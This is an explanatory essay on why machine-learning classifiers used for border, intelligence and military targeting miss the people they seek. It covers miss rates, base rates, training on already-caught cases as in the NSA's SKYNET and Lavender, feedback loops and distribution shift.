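# Why learned classifiers used for security targeting miss people who change or hide their behaviour

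## What a targeting classifier does and what counts as a missed case

A targeting classifier is a model that scores people, using data about them, so that an agency can select some of them for search, investigation or attack. Border police use such models to decide which travellers to question, and security services use them to decide which people on a long list to investigate. To build a learned classifier, engineers give a program records of past cases, some of them marked as the kind of person the agency wants to find. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its scores separate the marked cases from the rest as well as it can, so nobody writes the scoring rule by hand.

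Any such model makes two kinds of mistake. It selects people the agency has no interest in, and it misses people the agency is looking for. These missed cases are much harder to count. They also have causes that better engineering does not simply remove: the training cases are mostly people already caught, behaviour changes after training ends, and some of the people sought adapt or hide on purpose.

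McKendrick (2019) points out in *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism* that counterterrorism investigators traditionally work outwards from known suspects and half-discovered plots. A model that analyses the routine activity of a whole population, by contrast, might find people with no link to any open case. If the classifier misses these people, investigators may have no other way of noticing them.

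### From data to consequence

At a border crossing, the classifier takes in a traveller's passport details, licence plate, itinerary and past crossings, along with whatever other databases hold under the same name. It turns these into a score, which is higher the more the record resembles those of past targets. A target here is anyone who meets the operator's definition of a person the system should find. The operator sets a threshold, and officers select the people who score above it for a check, which may be a car search, an interview, a week of surveillance or an analyst's reading of the file. Depending on the findings, the result may be a seizure, an arrest or permission to proceed.

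The main American example is the Automated Targeting System of US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). A DHS privacy assessment describes it as a decision support tool that compares information on travellers, cargo and vehicles with law enforcement and intelligence data, using "risk-based scenarios". According to Just Security, officials write many of these scenarios as rules, drawing on enforcement data, classified intelligence and patterns they consider suspicious. MeriTalk reports that CBP is now adding machine learning to look for anomalous patterns before travellers arrive. Misses are counted the same way for a written rule and a learned score.

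Operators can choose whom to select in two ways. They can set a fixed threshold and select everyone who scores above it, however many people that is. Or they can set a fixed capacity and select, for example, the 500 people with the highest scores each day, in which case the cutoff score varies. San Ysidro, the crossing between Tijuana and San Diego, handles over 40,000 passenger vehicles a day, according to DHS testimony (2023). At a crossing that busy, the number of officers and inspection bays probably determines how many people are selected, whatever threshold an analyst would prefer.

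### The rates, and a worked example

Four quantities describe how well the selection works.

- Miss rate = targets not selected ÷ all targets
- False alarm rate = non-targets selected ÷ all non-targets
- Base rate = targets ÷ everyone scored
- Precision = targets selected ÷ everyone selected

In a hypothetical population of one million people, 100 are targets, a base rate of 0.01%. The non-targets' scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The targets' scores follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a mean of 3. The operator sets the threshold at 2.9.

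This is a good classifier by ordinary standards. A randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen non-target 98% of the time. But the threshold of 2.9 lies just below the middle of the targets' curve, so 46% of targets score below it. Only 0.19% of non-targets score above it, but there are nearly a million non-targets, so that is about 1,900 people.

| | Selected | Not selected | Total |
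|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 54 | 46 | 100 |
| Non-targets | 1,866 | 998,034 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,920 | 998,080 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 54 ÷ 1,920, or 2.8%. Thirty-five people go through a check for every target among them. The general formula, with b for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false alarm rate, is

precision = b(1 − m) ÷ [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

and it shows where the trouble comes from. When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless f is tinier still. Put the same classifier to work on a population in which 1% are targets, and precision jumps to about 75%. The miss rate does not move at all, because the base rate does not enter into it. A high precision therefore carries no information about how many targets got through.

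Overall accuracy, the share of all people whom the model sorts correctly, is misleading here. A rule that selects nobody would miss every target but still sort 99.99% of the million people correctly, which is a higher score than the 99.8% achieved by the classifier in the example.

An operator can reduce the 46% miss rate by lowering the threshold, but this selects more non-targets. Catching 90 of the 100 targets requires a threshold of about 1.72, which also selects about 42,900 non-targets. Catching 99 means selecting about a quarter of a million people. Reducing misses without selecting more non-targets requires a wider gap between the two curves, which depends on the data and on how the targets behave.

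When an agency can check only a fixed number of people, the miss rate also depends on how many innocent people are in the population. If the agency can check only 500 people, the effective threshold rises to about 3.31. The top 500 then contain about 38 of the 100 targets, precision improves to roughly 7.5% and the miss rate climbs to 62%. If the population then doubles while the 100 targets stay the same, a fixed threshold of 2.9 still catches 54 of them, with twice as many false alarms. Under the fixed capacity, the extra million innocent people push the cut-off up to about 3.5, and only 31 targets remain in the top 500. The agency therefore misses seven more targets, even though their behaviour has not changed.

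These figures illustrate a mechanism and don't predict how any particular system would perform, because real scores seldom follow neat bell curves and the exact shape of the tails matters a good deal at thresholds this extreme. Data on terrorism show the base-rate problem in a cruder form. McKendrick used statistics on Islamist terrorism offences in Britain to examine male converts to Islam, a subgroup that analysts had found over-represented among offenders. Fewer than three in ten thousand of them had a terrorism conviction, and more than 90% of the people convicted came from outside the subgroup. Used as a selection rule, this profile would have had a precision below 0.03% and a miss rate above 90%. Both rates count only convicted people as targets, so they leave out anyone the authorities never caught.

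### Misses by the classifier and misses by the system

Being selected is not the same as being found. In the example 54 targets go through a check, and checks fail too: the searcher overlooks the compartment, or the suspect gives good answers. Suppose the check exposes 80% of the targets who reach it. Then the agency finds 43 people and lets 11 go after examining them. The classifier's miss rate is still 46%, but the miss rate of the whole system is

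1 − (0.54 × 0.8) = 57%.

A sniffer dog or a telephone tip may also expose someone to whom the classifier gave a low score. This counts as a miss by the classifier but not by the security system as a whole.

The two kinds of miss need different repairs. More training data won't help if the search team is too small, and better searches can't catch people who are never selected for one. The 2017 Manchester suicide bombing appears to have been a miss by the wider system rather than by the classifier. McKendrick, citing an independent assessment of MI5 and police post-attack reviews, notes that an experimental algorithm had categorised the bomber as worth closer investigation before the attack. That selection was correct, so the case is not proof that algorithms cannot spot attackers. But one correct selection is poor evidence that the algorithm worked well unless we also know how many other people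 it selected.

Agencies' own records tend not to make this distinction. The agency records the 11 targets whom officers searched and released as "nothing found", the same entry it uses for the 1,866 genuine false alarms. Its files therefore show 1,877 fruitless checks, with nothing to identify the 11 targets.

### Why false alarms come to light and misses do not

A false alarm leaves a record because an officer spends an hour on a search and logs the result. The traveller also knows about the search and may complain or sue. A missed case produces no search or log entry, and the only person who knows about it has good reason to keep quiet. Authorities discover it only if the person later does something that others notice, or if another source, such as an informant or a random inspection, happens to identify them.

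In the example, the agency learns only about the 1,920 people it checked. The other 998,080 include 46 targets, or one in about 21,700, but the agency does not know that number, and its records would barely change if the number were far larger. Suppose that 1,000 of the presumed non-targets were in fact targets of a kind absent from the training cases, with scores distributed like everyone else's. The threshold would select about two of them. If the checks were perfect, the agency would find 56 targets instead of 54, a difference nobody would remark on, but it would be missing 95% of all targets.

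Feedback also tends to correct false alarms rather than missed cases. The Intercept (2018) reported that when DHS commissioned software to identify high-risk air passengers, the contract assumed there would be false positives and required accuracy to improve in response to them. A model can learn this way only from mistakes that someone has noticed. Human review has a similar limit, because a reviewer who sees only flagged cases can dismiss false alarms but can't find people the model failed to flag.

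Military use is a partial exception. After a missile strike, there may be no search to establish who was killed. False alarms can then go unrecorded, just as misses do, so the operator has no reliable count of either.

### When the definition of a target is in dispute

All of this assumes there is a fact about who the targets are. For customs there mostly is, because a thorough enough search would show whether a car contains fentanyl. Who counts as a target is harder to settle when the target is someone who intends an attack, because intentions change and most are never tested. It is harder still when the category is a label the operator itself applies, such as "militant", "gang associate" or "extremist".

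Biometric Update's *CBP intelligence platform sits at intersection of border enforcement and domestic surveillance* opens with an agent's remark, "now you're considered a domestic terrorist", and then describes the database behind it. CBP built this platform on top of the Automated Targeting System, and officers use it to turn records of encounters into intelligence reports that they can keep and share across DHS. One agent's remark is not an official definition, but it shows how much can depend on the word, since the operator may count someone as a target whom a court or most of the public would not.

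Changing the definition of a target can change the miss rate even if every score and selection stays the same. Suppose an agency counts 100 people as targets, only 20 of whom have planned violence, and it correctly selects 54 of the 100, made up of 4 of those 20 and 50 of the other 80. The agency misses 46% of targets by its own definition, but 80% if a target must have planned violence, in which case the 50 others it counts as successes are false alarms. People who disagree about whom the state may rightly look for could share all their data and still disagree about the miss rate, and more testing will not resolve that. Publishing the definition with the miss rate at least lets readers who reject the definition know to disregard the figure.

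### Where such systems are in use in 2026

The 2025 edition of DHS's AI inventory lists 238 uses. Law enforcement is the largest category, with 86 uses, including 49 at CBP and 29 at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). DHS rates 35 of the 86 as "high impact", meaning that the output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Most entries are not targeting classifiers in the strict sense. The list includes a model that looks for passport anomalies, face recognition, tip processing and an underwater vehicle. ICE's Enhanced Lead Identification & Targeting for Enforcement, despite its name, is a tool that helps officers extract information from rap sheets and warrants, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*.

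CBP asked industry in April 2026 for machine learning tools to analyse images of vehicles and cargo so that it could inspect more of them in less time, according to CDO Magazine's *US Customs and Border Protection Seeks AI Tools* (2026). FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* reported that the number of AI uses in the FBI's inventory more than doubled in a year, to 50, and that the bureau began about five projects that generate leads from suggested face matches and other data. None of its high-impact uses had completed the required risk management steps when the inventory came out. McKendrick recounts that ICE once wanted machine learning to vet visa applicants but gave up when it found that no such product was ready to buy.

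These inventories contain almost no information about errors. DHS affirms that it has sufficient monitoring protocols for Mobile Fortify, the app ICE officers use to match faces and fingerprints in the field, but it gives neither results nor a performance rate. ICE states that it does not itself train, test or evaluate the underlying models. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports both points, and also that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the inventory contained the information the rules require. An agency can evidently meet those rules without disclosing how often a system is wrong. In an earlier inventory, only 16% of the tools DHS had bought from contractors came with any information on performance metrics, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*,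 and those metrics need not include a miss rate.

A 2007 law requires DHS to report to Congress every year on its data mining, including "an analysis of the activity's efficacy" (DHS, *2011 Data Mining Report to Congress*, 2012). But an agency can demonstrate efficacy by counting seizures and arrests, and that count doesn't include what got through. The rules on testing may also be getting looser. An October 2026 update to DHS's AI policy lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in the policy, even the list of prohibited uses, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had not met even the administration's own minimal transparency standards.

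The best documented military system is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir software platform that grew out of a 2017 project to label drone footage. It uses satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, computer vision models trained on millions of labelled images detect objects and draw yellow boxes around potential targets and blue boxes around friendly forces and no-strike zones, and another component proposes a weapon for each target. Palantir maintains that humans select and approve what to strike, according to a Reuters story published by Newsmax as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

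Use of Maven grew fast during the American campaign against Iran in 2026. Pentagon officials said in September that it had grown from about 50,000 users in January to over 100,000, and that it had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson says that adding large language models raised the number of targets Maven could process in a day from about 1,000 to 5,000. She also describes an artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the software had flagged those targets. At that pace, human review may be a weak check between selecting a target and striking it.

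Officials publicly describe Maven's targets as mostly vehicles, buildings and weapons stores, whereas programmes such as the American SKYNET and the Israeli Lavender reportedly scored individual people. In the latest public test result, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts in the same Army evaluations, according to War on the Rocks. Nobody outside the programme can tell whether that gap has since closed. The result does not give a miss rate for people, and apparently not for objects either, since the software could lower its score by labelling a tank as a truck or by failing to notice the tank. Only an unnoticed tank would be a target that no analyst ever saw.

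## Learning from people who were already caught

A person enters the records used to train a targeting classifier only after being detected, perhaps because an informant gave them away or an officer happened to open the right suitcase. Traits that make people easy to detect are therefore common in the training data. Targets without those traits are rare or absent, so the model can be wrong about them from its first day in use, before anybody has changed their behaviour or tried to hide it.

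### What a test on known cases leaves out

In the hypothetical population of one million people, the 100 targets had a mean score of 3, and a threshold of 2.9 missed 46% of them. Suppose now that only half of the targets resemble the people caught in the past. The other half go about things differently, and their scores have a mean of 1.5. The same threshold misses 92% of this unfamiliar half. The miss rate for all targets is a weighted average:

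true miss rate = k × m(familiar) + (1 − k) × m(unfamiliar)

Here k is the share of all targets who resemble those already caught, and the two m terms are the miss rates for targets who do and targets who don't. If k is one half, the true miss rate is 0.5 × 0.46 + 0.5 × 0.92, or 69%, so the classifier selects 31 of the 100 targets, not 54. A test on known cases still gives a miss rate of 46%, because the files contain nobody from the second group.

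Engineers usually set some cases aside before training and test the model on those, so that it can't score well by memorising. This doesn't solve the problem, because the cases they set aside come from the same files as the rest.

A test on known cases measures only m(familiar), the miss rate for targets who resemble those already caught. If they make up half of all targets (k = 0.5), the true miss rate could be anywhere from 23%, if the model catches every unfamiliar target, to 73%, if it catches none. If they make up only a tenth, the range is about 5% to 95%. The value of k is also unknown. The true miss rate can be lower than the test suggests. For example, a force that had caught only its most careful smugglers, through years of undercover work, might find the clumsy ones easier to catch. More often, though, conspicuous people are the ones who get caught, and the test result is then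 too optimistic.

### SKYNET's seven couriers

The most detailed public record of such a test comes from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces slides from June 2012 in which NSA analysts describe a search for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan. The analysts had a handful of phones that they attributed to couriers and wanted to find others that "behave similarly". They scored about 55 million phone identifiers on 80 measurements of travel and calling habits, rather than following calls outwards from known suspects.

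The data on known couriers consisted of seven pairs, each a phone number and a SIM card identity. For each pair, the analysts trained a model on the other six and checked how the omitted pair scored. They drew 100,000 phone identifiers at random as examples of non-targets and assumed that none belonged to a courier. The model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. At a threshold that missed half of the couriers, it selected 0.18% of the random phones, or 180. If that rate held across all 55 million, it would select about 99,000.

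The 50% miss rate was a choice, and fixing it lets analysts compare methods by a single number. According to the slide's heading, the algorithms work at very low false alarm rates "if we're allowed to miss half of them". At the same miss rate, a simpler method that measured how closely each phone resembled the average courier selected 20% of the random phones, and guessing would select 50%. This is a reasonable way to compare methods, but it does not establish that the system, when used, would have missed half of all couriers, or that it could have done no better.

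Seven cases are also too few to estimate the miss rate at that threshold precisely. To miss half of the seven, the analysts must have put the threshold near the fourth, or middle, score. Even if new couriers are a random draw from the same population as the old ones, the middle of seven scores may by chance sit well below or well above the population's median. The share of new couriers who score below it follows a Beta(4,4) distribution, whose central 95% runs from about 18% to 82%. With 1,000 known couriers, the range would be 47% to 53%. If a test had found all seven, a true miss rate of up to 35% would still be plausible.

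That range accounts only for chance, not for the mixture problem. The NSA noticed these seven somehow, and they may have travelled or called more conspicuously than couriers it missed. They also may not be seven independent cases. If one courier used two of the phones, training on one and testing on the other made the test easier than the real task.

The choice of non-targets also mattered. In early experiments, the simpler method's miss rate equalled its false alarm rate at 10–20%. Performance was much worse when the analysts compared the couriers with phones that had appeared in Pakistan and never left the region. Couriers stand out less among people who live in the same places.

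To get more training data, the analysts then searched the agency's intelligence reports for the word "courier", took the mobile numbers from those reports and kept the ones with "interesting" travel patterns. With these cases added, the false alarm rate at a 50% miss rate fell from 0.18% to 0.008%, or eight phones in 100,000.

Part of this improvement is circular. The classifier measures travel, so the filter removed any reported courier whose travel looked ordinary. The model gained more examples like those it already recognised, but none of the kind it was likely to miss. The presenters then list unmonitored phones with interesting travel patterns among their findings, although they had filtered for such patterns. The exercise still had some value, because an analyst's use of the word "courier" in a report is separate evidence. If the miss rate still came from the original seven, the model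 did get better at separating them from everyone else, but it is unclear from the slides whether the test also included the added cases.

A more legible copy of the results, hosted by the ACLU, casts some doubt on the gain, because another measure in the table, the mean reciprocal rank, worsened from 1/9.9 to 1/14 when the analysts added the new cases. This measure is the average of 1 divided by each known courier's position in the ranked list. If the average covers seven couriers, one in second place and six nowhere near the top would give about 1/14. Other rankings would give the same value, but a measure that six missed couriers out of seven barely affect is a poor guide to misses.

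The presenters also judged the model by how many high-scoring phones were already "tasked", meaning that the NSA was already collecting their communications. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were tasked, whereas a random list of 500 would have included fewer than one. This overlap with the agency's earlier choices is some evidence that the model had learned something, but it does not show whether the model could find couriers the agency had never noticed. Among phones that had visited both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score belonged, according to the analysts, to an Al Jazeera employee. A reporter's work can involve much the same travel as a courier's.

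Outside criticism came in 2016, when Christian Grothoff and J.M. Porup published *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* in Ars Technica. Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic", according to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) quotes him as saying that the assessment is worthless if the agency tested on the same records it trained on. That objection does not hold for the seven couriers, because the slides describe testing on records that were not used for training. Ball also told SC Magazine that random forests are a good method but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative, and this criticism does hold.

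The headline claim about killings is much weaker. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* notes that Martin Robbins of The Guardian disputed both The Intercept's and Ars Technica's accounts of the programme. Jim Treinen, a security researcher, told SC Magazine that the algorithm probably only advised human analysts. The slides do not mention strikes, and an agency looking for al-Qaeda's leaders might well prefer to follow a courier rather than kill one. The slides' figures come from an experiment that the presenters called preliminary, and cannot be used as the miss rate of a working strike system.

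### Are there enough cases to learn from?

Six years before the SKYNET slides, Jonas and Harper (2006) argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* that no amount of skill would overcome such a shortage of known examples. Jeff Jonas was an engineer at IBM, and Jim Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Banks can model card fraud, they wrote, because they see many thousands of known cases a year. Major terrorist attacks happen once or twice every few years, and each is planned and carried out differently, so a model has no stable pattern to learn. They also rejected flagging anything unusual, since plenty of innocent people are unusual and an attacker can act normally.

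After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Hank Asher, who owned a data company called Seisint, wrote software to pick out likely terrorists in America, using ethnicity and religion among other traits. He ended up with a list of the 1,200 people he considered the greatest threats, and five of them were hijackers. Jonas and Harper present this as a false alarm problem, because more than 99% of the list was wrong. The list also missed 14 of the 19 hijackers, a miss rate of 74%, even though Asher built it after the attackers and their methods were known.

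Jonas and Harper preferred to start from known suspects and follow their connections. Before the September 11 attacks, the authorities knew of two of the hijackers, and the group shared addresses, phone numbers and a frequent flyer account. Following those links might have exposed much of the plot. But this approach also requires that someone has already been detected, and it works better against a group of 19 than against a lone attacker.

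A common reply is to look for activities less rare than attacks. According to a text on the website of EFF, a digital rights group, automatic alerts for attacks are almost certainly unachievable, but models might predict lower-level activities that are more common and more consistent, such as money transfers, recruitment and running front businesses. Analysts could then look more closely at the people the models select.

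Looking for supporting activities instead of attacks does provide more cases. If investigators have records of 2,000 illegal money transfers, they can measure how many similar transfers a model misses. But that miss rate applies only to money transfers, and an attacker who pays for everything from his wages will not appear in the data. SKYNET followed this strategy, since the NSA was looking for couriers, not attackers, and it still had only seven known couriers. Jonas and Harper assert without measurement that terrorism has no meaningful patterns, which is probably an overstatement. The shortage of examples is harder to dispute, and it affects testing as much as training, because an agency with seven cases can't show that its model works even if it does.

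### Treating everyone else as innocent

The SKYNET analysts had no list of confirmed non-couriers, so they used random phones instead. Machine learning researchers call this positive-unlabelled learning. Some people in the data are labelled as known targets (the positives), and the rest are unlabelled and may or may not be targets. According to *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017), one common technique is to treat the unlabelled cases as negatives and train a classifier to tell them from the labelled ones.

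This sounds reckless, but Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, proved that it can work. Let x stand for the data about a person. A classifier trained in this way estimates the probability that someone with data x is labelled, and the agency wants the probability that someone with data x is a target. Only targets receive labels, so

P(labelled | x) = P(target | x) × P(labelled | target, x)

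If the last term is the same number c for every target, the classifier's output is c times the probability the agency wants. Dividing the output by c gives that probability, but even the undivided output ranks people in the right order. In a simulation with 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, Elkan and Noto labelled 20% of the positives. From only 20 labelled examples, they estimated c at 0.193, close to the true value of 0.2.

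The result depends on c being constant. Elkan and Noto explicitly assume that the labelled positives are a completely random sample of all positives. For a security agency, P(labelled | target, x) is the chance that a target with data x has been caught, and agencies do not catch people at random.

Suppose two equally busy roads cross a border, and 1% of drivers on each are smugglers. Officers with dogs have worked the northern road for years and caught 40% of its smugglers, but only 2% have been caught on the southern road. The records therefore label 0.4% of northern drivers and 0.02% of southern drivers as smugglers. A model trained on these records scores northern drivers 20 times higher because of where the officers worked, although drivers on both roads are equally likely to be smuggling. Dividing both scores by the overall share of smugglers caught, 21%, doesn't correct this, because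 the ratio stays at 20.

Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, write the same point as a general formula, in which the distribution of labelled positives is a biased version of the distribution of all positives:

f(labelled) = [e(x) ÷ c] × f(all positives)

Here e(x) is the chance that a positive with data x receives a label, and c is its average. Where e(x) is zero, the training data contain no labelled positives, however many positives exist. An agency that knew e(x) could use existing statistical methods to correct for it in training. But the agency can estimate only the product of e(x) and the probability of being a target from its records. Few arrests on the southern road could mean few smugglers or few searches, and the arrest data alone would look the same in both cases.

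Bekker and Davis show that if targets are hard to catch only because they generally resemble innocent people, the classifier still ranks people correctly, with the likeliest targets scoring highest. Its test results are still too favourable, because the labelled cases are the easy ones. The condition fails whenever detection also depends on where the agency happened to look, as it does on the two roads.

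Specialists in positive-unlabelled learning do not regard random labelling as the norm. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) opens by describing most positive-unlabelled data as subject to selection bias, for instance because labelled cases are "more obviously positive". Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, call labelling that depends on a case's features "much more realistic" and propose a quick test of whether a data set meets the random-labelling assumption. Such a test could warn an agency against the simple method, which relies on that assumption, but it cannot supply examples of the targets the agency never caught. Hammoudeh (2020) points out that when behaviour changes after training, the known positives can become even less representative of the people being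 sought.

Elkan and Noto could check their method on real data because they had gone through the unlabelled cases. Earlier manual work had identified 348 of these 4,906 protein records as positives. To do the same, a security agency would have to investigate thousands of people with no evidence against them.

### Lavender

Human Rights Watch connects positive-unlabelled learning with Lavender, a tool that the Israeli military has reportedly used in Gaza to score residents on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Officers reportedly set the score above which the military can mark a person as a target for attack. The evidence for the method is a February 2023 talk by the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a machine learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that was first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this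 was either Lavender or another tool with the same underlying technology, but it could not inspect the tool.

The Israeli military disputes the description. In a statement to The Guardian, quoted in Elliott's *Expedient or Reckless?*, it called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The press reports, which rely on unnamed intelligence sources, say Lavender marked 37,000 men as potential targets and analysts spent about 20 seconds on each. A former military lawyer who replied to Elliott's article warned against accepting such sources uncritically. Elliott supposes that people wrote the criteria and the machine found whoever fitted them, which would make Lavender a set of rules rather than a learned classifier.

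If Human Rights Watch is right about the method, the known positives were people whom Israeli intelligence already suspected of links to an armed group. A 2021 book by Unit 8200's commander, Yossi Sariel, describes a very similar "target machine" and suggests that such a model might look for social connections, membership of a chat group with a known suspect, or frequent changes of phone or address. The last of these may be a sign of concealment, but the other two measure closeness to people already on file. A militant whose contacts were all unknown to Israeli intelligence would score low on both of those, and a civilian with a militant cousin might score high.

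Positive-unlabelled learning also requires every labelled case to be a true positive, but someone labelled on suspicion may not be one. Human Rights Watch notes that Israeli authorities define terrorist organisations broadly enough to have banned Palestinian human rights groups in the West Bank. If the training labels were that broad, the model would learn to find more people of the same kind. Human Rights Watch focuses on civilians wrongly selected, and neither it nor Elliott gives any figure for militants missed. Lavender's miss rate is therefore unknown, and the method can be criticised only for its assumptions.

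### When the model chooses its next training cases

So far the known targets have come from earlier detection, mostly by people. Once a classifier is in use, new cases start to come from its own selections. In the example with two kinds of target, the threshold selects 27 of the 50 familiar targets and 4 of the 50 unfamiliar ones. If the checks expose all 31, 87% of the new cases are familiar, although the two kinds are equally common. An alert analyst might learn a lot from the four unfamiliar cases, but simply adding all 31 to the training data mostly provides more examples of the kind of target the classifier could already detect.

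Researchers have studied this loop mainly in predictive policing, where software forecasts where crime will happen and police send patrols there. The software selects neighbourhoods rather than individuals, but the mechanism is the same. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared drug crime records in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use built from census data and a national health survey. Estimated use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two clusters of largely poor and non-white neighbourhoods than elsewhere.

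Lum and Isaac then ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a policing software company, on the police records for each day of 2011. It kept sending patrols to places that were already over-represented in the records. In another simulation, they assumed that a patrol finds 20% more crime wherever it goes, and added these extra crimes to the data. The gap in predicted crime between patrolled and unpatrolled places grew steadily. The algorithm missed drug users elsewhere in the city, and the new data would not have revealed them.

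The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not use any predictions PredPol had made for a police force. PredPol responded in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that it does not predict drug crime because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Critics also objected that people don't always take drugs where they live. Lum's group replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that most drug use happens indoors and that the feedback simulation would give the same result even if the estimates of drug use were wrong. PredPol largely concedes the general point when it avoids drug crime because the records depend on where police choose to look. A security agency seeking smugglers or plotters seldom has any other kind of record.

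*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models two areas as balls of two colours in an urn. Each day, a draw from the urn decides where the only patrol goes, and if the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes in. The paper proves that if both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of patrols settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls, rather than converging on an equal split. If the rates are 10% and 11%, all patrols end up in the second area with probability 1, although a correct allocation would send 48% of them to the first.

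Reports from the public weaken the effect because they arrive whether or not a patrol is there. If reports and patrol findings count equally, and reports reflect the true rates, the paper's formula puts the first area's share at 46%, close to the true share. If reports carry only 5% of the weight, the share drops to 29%. A targeting classifier is likely to be near the 5% case because, while burglary victims call the police, nobody reports a courier who passed unnoticed.

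Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If an area gets 90% of the patrols, the program discards 90% of the crimes found there, and it discards only 10% of those found in an area that gets 10% of the patrols. In their simulations, which used Oakland data and PredPol's algorithm, this brought the predictions back to roughly the true rates, though with a lot of noise. The correction assumes that patrols find crime at the rate it occurs, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is doubtful. It also requires at least a few patrols everywhere, because an area that police never visit has no records to reweight. The same is true of people whom a classifier never selects.

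## When the people being sought change after training

Even a model trained on a perfect sample of last year's targets would go out of date. A smuggler sells his van, a new motorway opens, or a militant group splits in two, while the model's parameters stay as they were after training. Some of these changes are attempts to avoid detection and many are not, but either kind can raise the miss rate.

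### What can change

Here, x stands for the data about a person and y for whether that person is a target. Researchers classify distribution shifts by which probabilities differ between training and use.

- Covariate shift: P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. People travel by different routes, for example, but a given record is as suspicious as it was before.
- Prior shift: P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. The base rate rises or falls, but targets and non-targets each look as they did.
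- Concept shift: P(y | x) changes. The same record now belongs to a target more often, or less often, than it used to.

For missed cases, the quantity that matters most is P(x | target), which describes how targets look in the data. Apart from the threshold t, the miss rate depends on nothing else:

miss rate = P(score(x) < t | target)

If only the base rate changes, the miss rate at a fixed threshold stays the same. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *TESSERACT*, a study of programs that detect malicious Android apps, by removing harmless apps from a test set until malware made up 90% of it instead of 10%. Precision improved, but recall, the share of malware caught (one minus the miss rate), did not change.

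When capacity is fixed, the miss rate can change even if the targets look the same. The table shows miss rates in the hypothetical population of one million people, with one change made at a time.

| Change | Fixed threshold of 2.9 | Fixed capacity of 500 checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 62% |
| 1,000 targets instead of 100 | 46% | 70% |
| Non-targets' mean score rises from 0 to 0.3 | 46% | 73% |
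| Targets' mean score falls from 3 to 2 | 82% | 90% |

With 1,000 targets, the agency catches about 296 people instead of 38, but a larger share of targets gets through because more of them are competing for the same 500 checks. When innocent people's scores rise, a fixed threshold produces about 4,660 false alarms instead of 1,866 but misses no more targets. If the agency can make only 500 checks, however, it misses more targets because some of the checks go to higher-scoring innocent people instead.

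Covariate shift can raise or lower the miss rate. For example, a model might catch 60% of the targets on one air route and 30% on another, where travellers on both routes are equally likely to be targets. If 80% of travellers take the first route, the miss rate is 46%. If the airline then changes its flights so that 80% take the second, the miss rate rises to 64%. P(y | x) stays the same, and the share of targets on each route changes only because the share of all travellers does.

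These categories overlap. By Bayes' rule, P(target | x) depends on the base rate and on how targets and non-targets look, so a change in any of these usually produces a concept shift as well. Researchers also use the terms loosely. Pendlebury and colleagues use "concept drift" for any difference between training data and later data that makes a model obsolete, so a paper that reports concept drift may not have shown that the targets themselves look different.

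### When targets' scores fall

Before the change, the threshold of 2.9 selected 54 of the 100 targets and 1,866 non-targets, a total of 1,920 people. Afterwards, it selected 18 targets and the same 1,866 non-targets, a total of 1,884. Missed targets rose from 46 to 82, while the number of alerts fell by less than 2%.

The number of alerts varies by chance between rounds of screening, with a standard deviation of about 44 (the square root of 1,920), so a drop of 36 could easily be chance. Averaging over a dozen rounds before and after the change would make the drop barely detectable, but only if everyone else's scores stayed the same. If the non-targets' mean score rose by 0.006 of a standard deviation, as it could during a school holiday, the 36 extra false alarms would cancel out the drop and the alert count would not reveal the shift.

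The number of targets found is more informative, because it falls from 54 to 18 if checks are perfect. But the agency would see the same fall if targets looked the same as before and only 33 remained. It could therefore attribute the fall to deterrence, and could not rule that explanation out from the screening records alone.

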